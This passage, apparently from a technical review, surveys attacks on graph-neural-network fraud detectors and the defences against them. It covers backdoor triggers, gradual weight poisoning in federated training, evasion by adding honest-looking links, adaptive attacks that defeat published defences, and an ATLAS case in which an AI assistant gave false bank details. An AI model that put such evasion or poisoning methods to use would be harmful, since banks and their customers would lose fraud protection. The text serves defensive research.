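Suppose the toy model has learned to lower an account's score by half the fraction of its neighbours that have some rare feature. Ordinary accounts never have this feature, so their scores don't change. Account A, with a value of 0.9 and neighbours at 0.8 and 0.7, links to two trigger accounts that have the feature and are each valued at 0.8. A's score would normally be 0.838, but half of its neighbours now have the feature, so the model subtracts 0.25 and A passes at 0.588. The trigger accounts can look as suspicious as A's other neighbours, whereas the new accounts in the earlier injection attacks had to look honest to lower A's score.

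*Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) used one fixed subgraph as the trigger in models that classify whole graphs. *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Graph Trojaning Attack (GTA), which generates a trigger with its own links and features for each target. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model that the victim finally uses. Tailored triggers are also harder to search for, because no single pattern works on every account.

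Later attacks were designed to make the triggers less conspicuous. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proposed UGBA, which selects nodes to poison within a small budget and makes the trigger nodes resemble the nodes they are attached to. A defence that cuts links between dissimilar nodes will miss them. But *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (2024) found that earlier attacks either succeeded too rarely or used triggers that an outlier detector could find. It proposed DPGBA, which trains the triggers to look like ordinary nodes.

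Since 2025, researchers have extended these attacks to other kinds of graphs and triggers. *HeteroBA* (2025) adds trigger nodes to graphs with several node types. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) gives the example of a cryptocurrency user who activates a backdoor by using the same smart contract as a particular account. *BadImplant* (2026) gives one model several target labels. According to *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025), enlarging a trigger eventually stops helping because a GNN collects information from only a few steps away and a large trigger visibly distorts the graph.

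### Finding the trigger and removing it

To change a prediction, a trigger needs either many nodes or a few very influential ones. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) bases a defence called PRAETORIAN on this observation. PRAETORIAN hides each node's features and measures how well a network can reconstruct them from the node's neighbours, since the nodes of a repeated trigger are easy to predict from one another. It also measures how much hiding a node changes the predictions for its neighbours. It treats nodes with high combined scores as suspicious.

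PRAETORIAN reduced the average success rate of four attacks on four public graphs from 85% to 0.55%, and clean accuracy was 0.6 percentage points lower than with no attack. When Yang and colleagues only deleted the suspects and retrained the model normally, the success rate was still 66%. The full defence also trains the model not to give the suspects their recorded labels, a step called unlearning.

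Some of that 66% may not come from a backdoor. Pan and Chen point out that DPGBA's triggers imitate the surroundings of the target class, so they can work even on a model trained on cleaned data. In fraud detection, the equivalent would be linking an account to several honest-looking ones, which is ordinary evasion. Retraining on trusted data can't fully remove that weakness, and banks have few labels they can fully trust.

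PRAETORIAN was weakest against an attack that a fraud ring could plausibly attempt. The attacker attaches a single trigger node only to nodes that already have the target label, so no label is false. A ring could do something similar with accounts that behave honestly until the bank has trained on them. When one graph contained ten such nodes, PRAETORIAN found only 28% of them, though it still reduced the attack's success rate from 54% to 18%.

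Attackers who added noise to their triggers could get above 80%, but this lowered clean accuracy by at least 10 points, which a defender would probably notice. This trade-off may not hold in a bank's much larger graph. On Cora, one of the two graphs in that test, 80 poisoned nodes are almost 4% of the training graph, but in a graph of ten million accounts they would hardly affect overall accuracy.

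Pan and Chen's defence, CoGBD, looks for nodes that are hard to reconstruct because they don't fit their neighbourhoods. This is nearly the opposite of PRAETORIAN's first test. A trigger can produce both signals, because its nodes may resemble one another but clash with the account they are attached to. CoGBD kept the attack success rate below 8% in every test, including those against SPEAR, an attack that hides the trigger in a node's own features and adds no links. An older defence, RIGBD, randomly removes links and looks for nodes whose predictions change a lot. SPEAR has no trigger links to remove, and it succeeded against RIGBD 62% to almost 100% of the time.

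CoGBD could make a fraud model miss real frauds. Because of heterophily, real frauds often don't fit their neighbourhoods, just as poisoned nodes don't. By default, CoGBD treats the 3% of nodes with the largest errors as suspects, which can be many times the number of frauds. Unlearning would teach the model not to recognise the frauds among them. A bank could limit this risk by unlearning only suspects labelled honest, since a fraudster would want that label.

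The two studies also report conflicting results for RIGBD, which *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (2024) introduced. On the OGB-arxiv graph, with 565 poisoned nodes in both experiments, GTA never succeeded against RIGBD in Pan and Chen's test but succeeded 95% of the time in Yang and colleagues'. Each study reports near-zero attack success rates against its own defence, so an institution should repeat the comparison on its own data before choosing a defence.

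Neither study used fraud data. Three of their four graphs are citation networks, and the fourth comes from the photo site Flickr. *HeteroBA* mentions fraud detection as a reason to study such attacks, but there is still no evidence on how well these triggers or defences work on labelled payment graphs.

### Who could plant a backdoor?

The methods above require different kinds of access.

| Attacker | What he controls | Method that fits |
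|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | Records, and perhaps labels, for many customers | Triggered examples with false labels |
| Supplier of a pretrained model | Parameters and design | Weight poisoning or a hidden output layer |
| Insider | Some labels, or the training code | False labels, or code that adds the trigger during training |
| Partner in joint training | Its own records and the updates it sends | Training on triggered examples before sending an update |
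| Fraud ring | Its own accounts, but not their labels | Triggers on accounts that behave honestly |

*Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), a case study from insurance, argues that an insider could plant a trigger by altering just one branch's data. It adds that dropping duplicate records could stop an attacker who inserts the same record many times. A bank that buys a finished model can't screen the training data this way, so it depends on testing the model and on provenance records.

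Suppose ten banks train the toy model with federated learning, and a server averages their weights. One bank wants the model to subtract half the share of neighbours with the rare feature. The other nine have no accounts with that feature, so they don't change its weight, which starts at zero. The dishonest bank can send a weight of 5 to make the average 0.5, but the server might flag such a large value. The bank could instead add 0.5 to the shared weight in each of ten rounds and reach the same average.

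### Sabotage without a backdoor

A dishonest partner can also cause errors at scoring time without changing the trained model. *Graph-Fraudster* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studies vertical federated learning, where institutions have the same customers but hold different information about them. Each institution runs its own GNN and sends a list of numbers for each customer to a server, which joins the lists and produces the final score. A lending platform could alter its own records so that a bank lends to someone with poor credit.

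The attacker knows the server model's structure and can query it for probabilities, but can't see its parameters. He first trains a network to guess the numbers the other partners sent, adjusting the guesses until the server returns the same probabilities as before. He then trains a copy of the server model on these guesses and uses the copy's gradient to work out how the numbers he sends should change. Finally, he looks for the link in his own graph that would bring those numbers closest to the values he wants.

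With two partners, changing one link per target reduced accuracy on the Cora citation graph from 72% to 44%. Changing a random link reduced it to 66%, and using Nettack reduced it to 54%. Part of the effect comes from the graph's sparsity, since each partner's half had only about two links per node. On a graph of political blogs with about 14 links per node, accuracy fell from 92% to 71%. None of the five graphs contained financial data.

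The attack usually became weaker as more partners joined, because each contributed less to the score. On the PubMed citation graph, it almost stopped working with six partners. On the Citeseer citation graph, however, it became stronger again at six, apparently because the random split had given the attacker some of the most useful features. Chen and colleagues tried two defences. Adding noise to the numbers each partner sends barely helped, and sending only the largest numbers helped more but inconsistently. Both also reduced accuracy when there was no attack.

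Retraining the server model would not fix this problem, because its parameters were never corrupted. However, the attack needs frequent queries, which the server's operator could detect.

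## Do real fraudsters attack models in these ways?

Researchers carried out almost all the attacks described so far, using data they already had. Fraudsters certainly disguise their payments, and there is some evidence that they adjust to particular detection systems. There is very little evidence that they compute attacks on a model, but such attacks would be hard to notice.

### Three kinds of behaviour that look alike

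Suppose a launderer moves 30,000 euros in ten payments of 3,000. He may simply think that small payments attract less attention. That would be ordinary concealment, which doesn't depend on how the bank detects laundering. He would keep splitting payments this way even if the bank replaced its model.

A fraudster may instead be adapting deliberately, having learned that his bank reviews payments above 3,100 euros. Such payments tend to cluster just below the limit and shift when the bank changes it. The best example of deliberate adaptation so far is the wave of attacks in January 2023 on which Tan and colleagues tested GAMER.

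A fraudster may have used software to search for a set of payments that gives his account a low score, which is a computed attack. The payments alone can rarely prove this, because a lucky guess could produce the same set. Better evidence would be a surrogate model on a seized computer, or a long series of attempts in which each depends on the result of the last.

### Do launderers know where the alerts begin?

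*Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023; published in a criminology journal in 2025) tested for deliberate adaptation at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. Smurfing means splitting a large payment into smaller ones that stay below a threshold. Spar Nord keeps its alert thresholds secret, but an employee could leak them.

The method compares the bank's payments with those it would expect if nobody were avoiding the threshold. It sorts the payments into bins by size, on a logarithmic scale, and fits a smooth curve to the bins outside the range that smurfing would affect. It then calculates

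ζ = (observed − expected share just below the threshold) + (expected − observed share just above it).

If the curve predicts 8% of payments just below the threshold and 5% just above it, and the bank sees 8.4% and 4.8%, ζ is 0.6 percentage points. To allow for chance, the team recalculated ζ on 10,000 random resamples of the data and took the value that 95% of the results exceeded. If this lower limit is above zero, the test indicates smurfing.

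The team tried the method on simulated payments, then applied it to real ones from 2019. The table gives ζ in percentage points, with the lower limit in brackets. The bank keeps the two types of payment confidential.

| Payments | Bins counted above the threshold | Simulated, no smurfing | Simulated, 0.5% smurfed | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, about 50,000 | 1 | −0.06 (−0.32) | 1.20 (0.90) | −0.97 (−1.25) |
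| Type A | 2 | −0.46 (−0.85) | 1.05 (0.61) | −3.22 (−3.61) |
| Type B, about 250,000 | 1 | −0.02 (−0.17) | 1.25 (1.08) | 0.12 (−0.01) |
| Type B | 2 | −0.02 (−0.23) | 1.50 (1.29) | −0.27 (−0.45) |
| Type B | 3 | −0.05 (−0.48) | 1.88 (1.47) | −0.46 (−0.83) |

None of the results on real data indicates smurfing, although one for type B came close. When only 0.1% of simulated payments were smurfed, the method detected it in two of three settings for type B but missed it for type A.

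The result for type B is fairly convincing, because smurfing 0.5% of payments would have stood out. The result for type A is much weaker. With two bins above the threshold, the real estimate was −3.22, far below the −0.46 in the simulation without smurfing, so the curve evidently fitted the real payments badly. In the simulation, smurfing 0.5% of payments raised the estimate by about 1.5 points. The same rise in the real data would have brought the estimate only to about −1.7, and the test would still not have detected the smurfing.

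The bins are also wide. Given the spread of the simulated payments, the bin below the threshold covers payments from roughly half the threshold up to the threshold itself. The test would miss a launderer who kept his payments below half the threshold.

Spar Nord later stopped using the type A threshold, so Jensen and colleagues could run a second check. They compared the payments from the month before the change with those from the same period a year later and found no significant difference (p = 0.26). But type A had only about 4,200 payments a month in 2019, so a shift would have to be around three percentage points for the test to detect it. Launderers who knew the old threshold may also not have heard that the bank had dropped it.

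The researchers accept that a null result can't prove that the bank's controls work, and that they haven't tested their assumptions about how launderers behave. Their method also works only for fixed thresholds. A learned model has no single amount below which a payment is safe, so launderers who adapted to such a model might not cluster their payments around one amount.

### The case against computed attacks

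Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that research on attacks has diverged from what real attackers do. The team, which included researchers from Meta and Norton, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail).

They then looked at a commercial detector of phishing websites. In July 2022, it could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Among the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques known for decades. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue of attacks on AI, includes the same case. It reports that the phishers' altered company logos got past the model that detects imitated brands, but other parts of the detector still caught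 the pages.

Another part of the argument is that an attacker has to get past a whole system. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers, and the outer ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The final decision combines several layers and comes with a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. A fraudster would face similar difficulties at a bank that combines a GNN with payment limits, device checks and delayed reviews.

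Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that attackers choose whatever takes the least effort, and that counting queries, as researchers do, is a poor measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who values his time might well prefer the third-place team's method.

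Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 78 considered only deep learning, and only three gave any cost in money. The bias toward deep learning matters for fraud because many institutions use boosted trees.

In the phishing study, however, the researchers examined only pages that the detector was uncertain about. A page that it confidently classified as harmless would not have been in the sample, so the most successful attacks were the ones the study was most likely to miss. The researchers write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

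*Real Attackers* is still influential. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Does an attacker need gradients?

A gradient only speeds up the search for a successful attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could follow much the same strategy without one, by making random changes and keeping whichever works best. FRAUD-RLA, the attack described earlier that learns from accepted and declined payments, doesn't need gradients from the bank's model either. But an attacker without gradients usually has to make more attempts, and at a bank he can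 lose a card or an account with each one.

A fraudster can avoid most of that cost by practising on a surrogate model. In an exercise that MITRE records, researchers found that the email filter Proofpoint left its scores in the headers of the messages it processed. They sent many emails, trained a copy of the filter on the scores, and used what they learned from it to get past the real one. In another, Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of the company's own malware detectors without access to its model. They reverse-engineered the software on the user's computer that prepares the detector's inputs, used gradients to attack a surrogate, and evaded the real detector with most of their altered files.

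An attacker could use the scores that Proofpoint revealed and the part of Kaspersky's detector that ran on the user's machine. A bank's fraud model is harder to copy if the bank returns only "accepted" or "declined" and calculates the model's features on its own servers. These exercises therefore support the reply more strongly for security software than for fraud models, unless the fraudster has help from an insider.

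Automation also weakens the argument from cost. The contest shows that expert guessing could compete with computation in 2021, but copying software costs less than hiring experts. Someone who wrote a working attack on a common fraud model could sell it to people who know nothing about machine learning. Criminals already sell deepfake tools this way.

Whether a fraudster finds a weakness by guessing or by computing may matter less to a bank than to researchers, because the damage can be just as great either way. The distinction matters more when the bank decides what to defend against first. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge can still be worth having, because such attackers are the most common.

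### Crimes and exercises in ATLAS

MITRE labels each ATLAS case study as an incident or an exercise. The table lists those closest to fraud, identity checks and poisoned data.

| Case | Label | Who did it | What they attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax office | Incident | Two people, who collected $77 million | Face recognition, through a hijacked camera |
| ID.me | Incident | One man, who collected at least $3.4 million | A check that compares a selfie with an identity document |
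| ProKYC | Incident | Criminals selling a deepfake tool | Identity checks at financial services |
| Altered logos | Incident | Unknown phishers | One model in a phishing detector |
| VirusTotal | Incident | Unknown | A shared collection of malware samples |
| iProov | Exercise | The company's red team | Face checks in mobile apps |
| Proofpoint | Exercise | Security researchers | An email filter |
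| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Exercise | Security researchers | An AI assistant, which gave the user false bank details for a transfer |
| Android apps | Exercise | Academic and industry researchers | Models inside 54 apps, some of them for financial services, that were open to backdoors |

MITRE also uses the label "incident" for cases that aren't crimes, such as one in which outside researchers found that the face-recognition company Clearview AI had left its source code exposed. The Shanghai and ID.me cases are the clearest examples in the table of criminals defeating an AI system for money.

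Neither required an attack on the scale of those in the previous sections. The man in the ID.me case used stolen personal details and photographs of himself in a wig to get fake driving licences. He then wore the same wig in the selfie so that it matched the licence. He filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefit in California between October 2020 and December 2021, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

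The VirusTotal incident is the only poisoning case in the table. The security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a program that rewrites code to produce many variants of one file, which had reached VirusTotal within a short time. Some of the variants wouldn't run. The case shows that an outsider can flood a shared data source, but MITRE doesn't report that any detector became less accurate as a result. In banking, the closest equivalent would be a shared list of suspicious devices or accounts that many firms contribute to.

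None of the cases in the table involves a model that scores accounts or payments by their links, so they don't support the claim that criminals already attack transaction graphs. They do support the idea that criminals will attack an AI system when it prevents them from getting money.

### Fraud committed with AI

A fraudster can use AI without attacking the bank's risk model. ProKYC, for example, creates a fake identity document and a deepfake video of the person on it. Maor (2024), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, reported that criminals were selling it for use against cryptocurrency exchanges that check new customers with an identity document and a camera.

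Sources differ on how much harm the deepfake tool ProKYC has done. OECD's *Deepfake Tool ProKYC Exploited for Crypto Exchange Fraud* (2024), an entry in a monitor that classifies press reports, says the tool has directly led to fraudulent accounts and financial losses. MITRE describes only how a criminal could use it.

A deepfake that gets a false customer past a face-recognition model is an evasion attack on that model. A separate transaction model scores the customer's later payments, and the deepfake doesn't change that model's inputs or training. The same is true of a synthetic identity, an invented person whose details may be partly real. Figures on the growth of deepfake fraud therefore don't measure how often anyone attacks transaction models.

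Deepfakes can still help with a graph attack, because a ring that injects new accounts into a transaction graph first has to open them, and a tool that defeats identity checks makes that easier. To tell whether a ring also attacked the graph, investigators would need to look at what it did with the accounts. Using them only to receive stolen money would not be a graph attack, but linking some of them to existing mule accounts to make the mule accounts look more legitimate would be.

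### Why successful attacks are hard to see

A successful attack, like any other missed fraud, usually stays in the bank's records as an honest transaction, so nobody reports an attack.

Suppose a bank suffers 1,000 frauds in a year, of which 100 are computed attacks. Its model catches 80% of the ordinary frauds but only 10% of the computed attacks.

| | Ordinary frauds | Computed attacks | Computed share |
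|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Caught by the model | 720 | 10 | 1.4% |
| Also counting complaints about half the missed cases | 810 | 55 | 6.4% |

Attacks seem rarer than they are because the more effective ones are less likely to be detected. Complaints correct part of this undercount for card fraud, but much less of it for money laundering.

Email security has the same problem. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months, which was possible only because recipients had recognised and reported them. A complaint also reveals the fraud but not why the model missed it, so the 45 extra computed attacks in the example would probably look like ordinary misses.

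The less likely real attacks are to be reported, the less a lack of reports should reassure a bank. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that criminals are computing attacks on bank models at 50%. If she believes that real attacks would have had a 10% chance of producing a public report by now, finding none should lower her estimate only to 47%. If she had put that chance at 80%, her estimate should fall to 17%. The 10% figure seems more realistic than 80%, because banks may not recognise an attack and have little reason to publicise one.

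The same reasoning doesn't justify assuming that attacks are common, since a bank would also see no reports if nobody were attacking. Investigating a random sample of low-scoring accounts would show how much fraud the model misses. To find out whether any of it came from a computed attack, investigators would still need the fraudster's software or a record of his attempts.

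## Which changes to the model make it more robust?

A bank can change how its model learns, which links the model uses, or how the model combines information from neighbours. Most published defences of this kind lose much of their benefit once the attacker knows about them. Adversarial training has the best experimental support, but it protects mainly against the kinds of change the bank trains on. Researchers can also prove that no attack within a stated budget will change a decision, but so far only for small budgets.

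### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest loss on the real graph. Adversarial training looks for those with the lowest loss on the worst graph an attacker could produce:

min over θ, max over Ĝ within the budget, of Σ loss( f(i, Ĝ; θ), yᵢ ).

Adversarial training can only be approximated on a large graph. The training program attacks the current model, updates the parameters on the attacked graph, and repeats. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) used 20 attack steps for every update, so training takes roughly twenty times as much computation. Memory had been a bigger obstacle, because an earlier method stored a number for every pair of nodes. That would take several terabytes on OGB-arxiv, which has about 170,000 nodes. Gosch and colleagues sampled blocks of possible edges instead and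 needed less than 20 gigabytes.

They also found that earlier studies had given a false impression of robustness by testing transductively, with the test nodes already in the training graph. In that setting, a defence can be perfectly robust by storing the clean graph and using it in place of any altered one. A bank that did this would ignore every payment made since it trained the model.

Real networks learned something similar through self-training, in which a first model predicts the missing labels and a second model trains on those predictions. The predictions come from the clean graph and cover the test nodes, so training on them gives the second model the labels it should output under attack. On the Cora citation graph, self-training produced most of the robustness that earlier work had credited to adversarial training. Adversarial training alone sometimes made the network less robust.

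Gosch and colleagues then kept the test nodes out of training. The table shows accuracy on the Citeseer citation graph, where the attacker knew the model and had an edge budget of 25%. Under "local limits", the attacker could also change only a limited number of edges at each node. Adversarial training used attacks with local limits.

| Model | Training | No attack | Attack with local limits | Attack without local limits |
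|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| GCN | Adversarial | 71.8% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| GPRGNN | Adversarial | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| Soft-Median | Ordinary | 72.9% | 61.5% | 52.6% |

Adversarial training helped GPRGNN much more than the GCN, with little loss of accuracy when not under attack. GPRGNN learns how much weight to give a node's own features and those of nodes at each distance, while a GCN's architecture fixes these weights.

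The toy model shows why that freedom helps. When account A's own value of 0.9 has a weight of one half, five honest neighbours are enough to hide A. If training changed the weights to 0.8 for an account's own value and 0.2 for its neighbours' mean, A's score could never fall below 0.74, so no number of honest neighbours would hide it. But the bank would miss some mule accounts it now catches. A mule account with a value of 0.4 and two neighbours at 0.9 scores 0.65 with equal weights and only 0.50 with the new ones.

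### The budget decides what the model learns

A model can become robust to changed edges by ignoring edges, and adversarial training encourages this when the limit on the attacker's changes, called the budget, is badly chosen. On the Cora-ML citation graph, a budget of 5% allows 798 edge changes, but most nodes have fewer than three edges, so the attacker can replace the entire neighbourhood of many nodes. Gosch and colleagues found that GPRGNN almost stopped using the graph when trained against such attacks on a small social network. When they also limited the changes at each node, usually to half its existing edges, the model kept using the edges.

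Limiting an attacker to changing half as many links as an account already has would be a poor choice for fraud. Account A has two links, so the limit would allow one change, but A needs five new payments to escape detection. A fraudster can easily make more payments than he has made so far. A bank would do better to set the limit by what payments and accounts cost him. If one kind of link is so cheap that he could add many of them to any account, a model may be right to learn to ignore it.

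The citation graphs are also more homophilous than most fraud data. On Squirrel, a graph where neighbours often belong to different classes, adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy under attack from 28.4% to 33.8%, a smaller gain than on Citeseer, and reduced its ordinary accuracy from 40.0% to 37.8%. Results in finance also vary by architecture. Adversarial training helped the networks in FraudBench and the Delft study but made sampling-based models less robust on Ethereum.

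Adversarial training is meant to defend against evasion attacks. If someone has already poisoned the graph, the bank has no clean version to start from, and training on variations of the poisoned graph could reinforce the attack.

### Deleting links that look wrong

Other defences are designed to remove the attacker's edges. GNNGuard compares the lists of numbers that describe the two nodes an edge connects. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It deletes edges with a similarity below 0.1 and gives more weight to the remaining edges whose nodes are more similar. It repeats the comparison in every round of message passing.

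Pro-GNN learns a new graph while it trains the model. It starts from the recorded graph and adjusts the strength of each link to fit the labels. It also penalises graphs that differ too much from the original, have many links, link nodes with different features, or have a high-rank adjacency matrix (one that takes many separate patterns to describe).

Both defences treat an edge between dissimilar nodes as suspicious. This works well for citation graphs, because papers mostly cite papers on the same subject and published attacks tend to link dissimilar ones. It works poorly for transaction graphs, because fraudsters often have genuine links to dissimilar accounts, such as those of their victims.

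Suppose the toy model deletes every link between accounts whose values differ by more than 0.5, and gives an account with no remaining links its own value as its score.

| Account | Own value | Neighbours' values | Score without filter | Score with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, after paying five honest accounts | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.7 and five at 0.1 | 0.593 | 0.825 |
| A mule paid by two known fraudsters | 0.3 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.625 | 0.300 |
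| A fraudster who knows the filter | 0.7 | 0.8, 0.7 and two at 0.2 | 0.588 | 0.588 |

The filter completely undoes A's attack, but it also hides the mule because it deletes the payments that would have exposed him. A ring could exploit this by making its mules behave as differently as possible from its other accounts.

The fraudster in the last row scored 0.725 before he made any extra payments. He pays two accounts that are just similar enough for the filter to keep. He would have needed to pay two honest accounts even without the filter, so the defence doesn't increase the number of payments he has to make.

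### What happens when the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence, like the last attack in the table. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 published defences in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* and found that hardly any had been tested against an adaptive attack. In most evaluations, researchers had designed the attack against an ordinary GCN and then tested the defended model on the resulting graph.

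The team chose seven well-known defences, including GNNGuard and Pro-GNN, before running any experiments, and designed attacks for each. They tuned the defences first so that poor settings would not make the defences look weaker than they were. Generally, the attacker finds the part of a defence that blocks the attack or its gradient, and replaces it with a smooth approximation while searching for edges to change. The attacker then tests those changes on the complete defence.

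SVD-GCN replaces the table of connections with a simplified version that keeps only the broadest patterns, so most of an attacker's edges disappear. Mujkanovic and colleagues calculated how well each possible edge would survive the simplification and chose edges that would. By changing at most 2% of the edges, they reduced accuracy on Cora ML to below 24%. Links to nodes that already had many neighbours worked particularly well. The nearest equivalent in a bank would be a payment to a large shop, which anyone can make.

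To compare results across budgets, they measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of changed edges. For attacks on the whole graph, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores links, since below that level discarding the graph would be better. Adaptive attacks reduced this measure of robustness by 40% on average compared with the usual attacks. Almost half the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. Soft-Median and GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, kept some advantage in some tests, but less than their original papers reported.

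These attacks did not always take much expertise or computing. A first working attack on Jaccard-GCN, a defence that deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features, took about half an hour to develop, and one on SVD-GCN took three days. The best attack on single nodes was usually a search that tried every possible single-edge change, kept the most damaging one, and repeated. The search uses no gradients, so a defence can't stop it by hiding them.

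The 40% figure doesn't apply directly to fraud. The attackers could edit any edge in two small citation graphs, and their attacks on GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median relied unusually heavily on deleting edges. A fraudster can't delete past payments.

*GPromptShield* (2026) attributes these failures to defences that use a fixed property, such as similarity, to separate real edges from hostile ones. An attacker can defeat such a defence by choosing edges with that property. The paper describes an alternative by Li and colleagues, who train a detector on attack-generated edges instead of choosing the property by hand. This should be harder to evade, but the detector's performance still depends on how closely its training attacks resemble the real one.

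### Selecting neighbours for fraud detection

CARE-GNN was an early attempt to handle fraudsters who surround themselves with honest neighbours. A small network uses each node's features to estimate how likely the node is to be fraudulent. The model then keeps only the neighbours whose estimates are closest to the node's own. It does this separately for each type of link, and during training it adjusts how many neighbours of each type to keep. Because the model compares these estimates instead of all the features, two fraudsters can count as similar even if they spend their money differently.

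This did not protect it on either the news graph or YelpChi from MonTi, the attack that adds new nodes to hide a ring. An attacker who can choose the features of his new accounts can presumably make many of them similar enough for the selector to keep.

Wu, Liu and colleagues, in *Safeguarding Fraud Detection from Attacks* (2024), took a different approach, closer to Pro-GNN. Their model, GLSGNN, splits the table of connections A into three matrices, A = UΣVᵀ, a step called singular value decomposition. SVD-GCN uses the same decomposition and discards the smaller components. GLSGNN keeps them all and treats the three matrices as parameters to learn, so that it can correct the graph without losing detail. The corrected graph goes into a two-layer attention network, which trains at the same time to minimise

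classification error + 0.0005 × density + 0.0005 × mixed links + 0.1 × change from the original graph.

The density term discourages extra edges. The mixed-links term is

½ Σ Aᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)²,

where y is 1 for fraud and 0 for honest. A full-strength link between a fraudster and his victim adds 1 to this sum, and a link between two honest accounts adds nothing. GLSGNN therefore penalises heterophily too, though only slightly. Wu and colleagues write the sum over all nodes and don't explain what it uses for those whose labels the model isn't supposed to know.

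They tested the model on 13,643 medical insurance claims, 38% of them fraudulent, and on 11,944 Amazon users, 7% of them fraudulent. Two claims are linked if they share a provider or patient within a certain period.

The attack picks fraudulent nodes at random and disguises them before training. For an insurance claim, it replaces fields such as the reimbursement with random values from the middle fifth of the range for honest claims. It also replaces the claim's provider with one from a random honest claim. The new links follow the dataset's linking rule, which makes them more realistic than MonTi's. But a fraudulent clinic could hardly get paid for a claim that names another provider. On the Amazon dataset, the attack alters random features and adds links directly.

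The table shows ROC AUC with no attack and at the highest attack rate, 25%. GAT is an attention network with no special defence, and RT-GCN is an earlier defence that also cleans the graph.

| Model | Amazon, no attack | Amazon, attacked | Insurance, no attack | Insurance, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.830 | 0.824 | 0.694 | 0.646 |
| GAT | 0.916 | 0.883 | 0.688 | 0.686 |
| Pro-GNN | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.571 | 0.619 |
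| RT-GCN | 0.976 | 0.966 | 0.534 | 0.535 |
| GLSGNN | 0.967 | 0.965 | 0.730 | 0.733 |

GLSGNN was clearly the best detector on the insurance claims and about level with RT-GCN on Amazon. The table provides little evidence that GLSGNN is more robust, because the attack hardly harmed any of the models. On Amazon, even the undefended GCN lost less than 0.01. Amazon users have at least 368 links on average, so a few false ones would barely change a user's neighbourhood. On the insurance claims, the GCN scored 0.643 at an attack rate of 5% and 0.696 at 10%, so its apparent losses are probably mostly due to chance.

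The attack was also random rather than adaptive, and Wu and colleagues do not describe any change to the labels. If the disguised frauds kept their correct labels, the model was trained on correctly labelled examples of disguised fraud, which is close to adversarial training.

The results without an attack are more informative about graph cleaning. Pro-GNN did worse than a plain GCN on both datasets. It may have removed useful links between unlike accounts, but poor tuning could also explain the result. CARE-GNN scored 0.944 on Amazon but 0.588 on the insurance claims, where GraphSAGE scored 0.689.

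GLSGNN would also be difficult to use at a bank. With a million accounts, U and V could each have up to a trillion entries. Wu and colleagues already had to use a subset of the insurance data because their computing power was limited. The corrected graph also covers only the accounts present during training, so the bank would have to relearn it to score new accounts.

### Replacing the mean with a median

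A model can also limit a neighbour's influence by combining neighbours' values differently, for example by taking their median instead of their mean. If a faulty or hostile record gives account A a third neighbour with a value of −5, the mean of A's neighbours falls from 0.75 to −1.17 and A's score falls from 0.825 to −0.13. The median of 0.8, 0.7 and −5 is 0.7, so a model that used the median would score A at 0.80 and still flag it.

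The median is worse than the mean when the attacker adds ordinary-looking neighbours. Suppose A pays three honest accounts valued at 0.1. Its neighbours' values are now 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, so the median is 0.1 and A's score is 0.5. Three payments are enough to hide A, whereas the mean required five. The median resists change only while the added neighbours are in the minority, and a small account has few genuine neighbours to outnumber.

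A bank can stop values like −5 more simply by rejecting anything outside the valid range. If it replaced −5 with 0, the mean would give A a score of 0.70. A median can also discard evidence, such as an account's links to three known mules when its other twenty counterparties are ordinary.

Soft-Median, the version in Gosch and colleagues' table, averages the neighbours but gives exponentially less weight to those further from their median. With the setting used there, neighbours with values of 0.8, 0.7 and −5 would average about 0.74, because the last one has almost no weight. On Citeseer, Soft-Median raised accuracy under the attack with local limits from 45.3% to 61.5% without adversarial training. But its protection also depends on most neighbours being genuine.

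### Graph transformers

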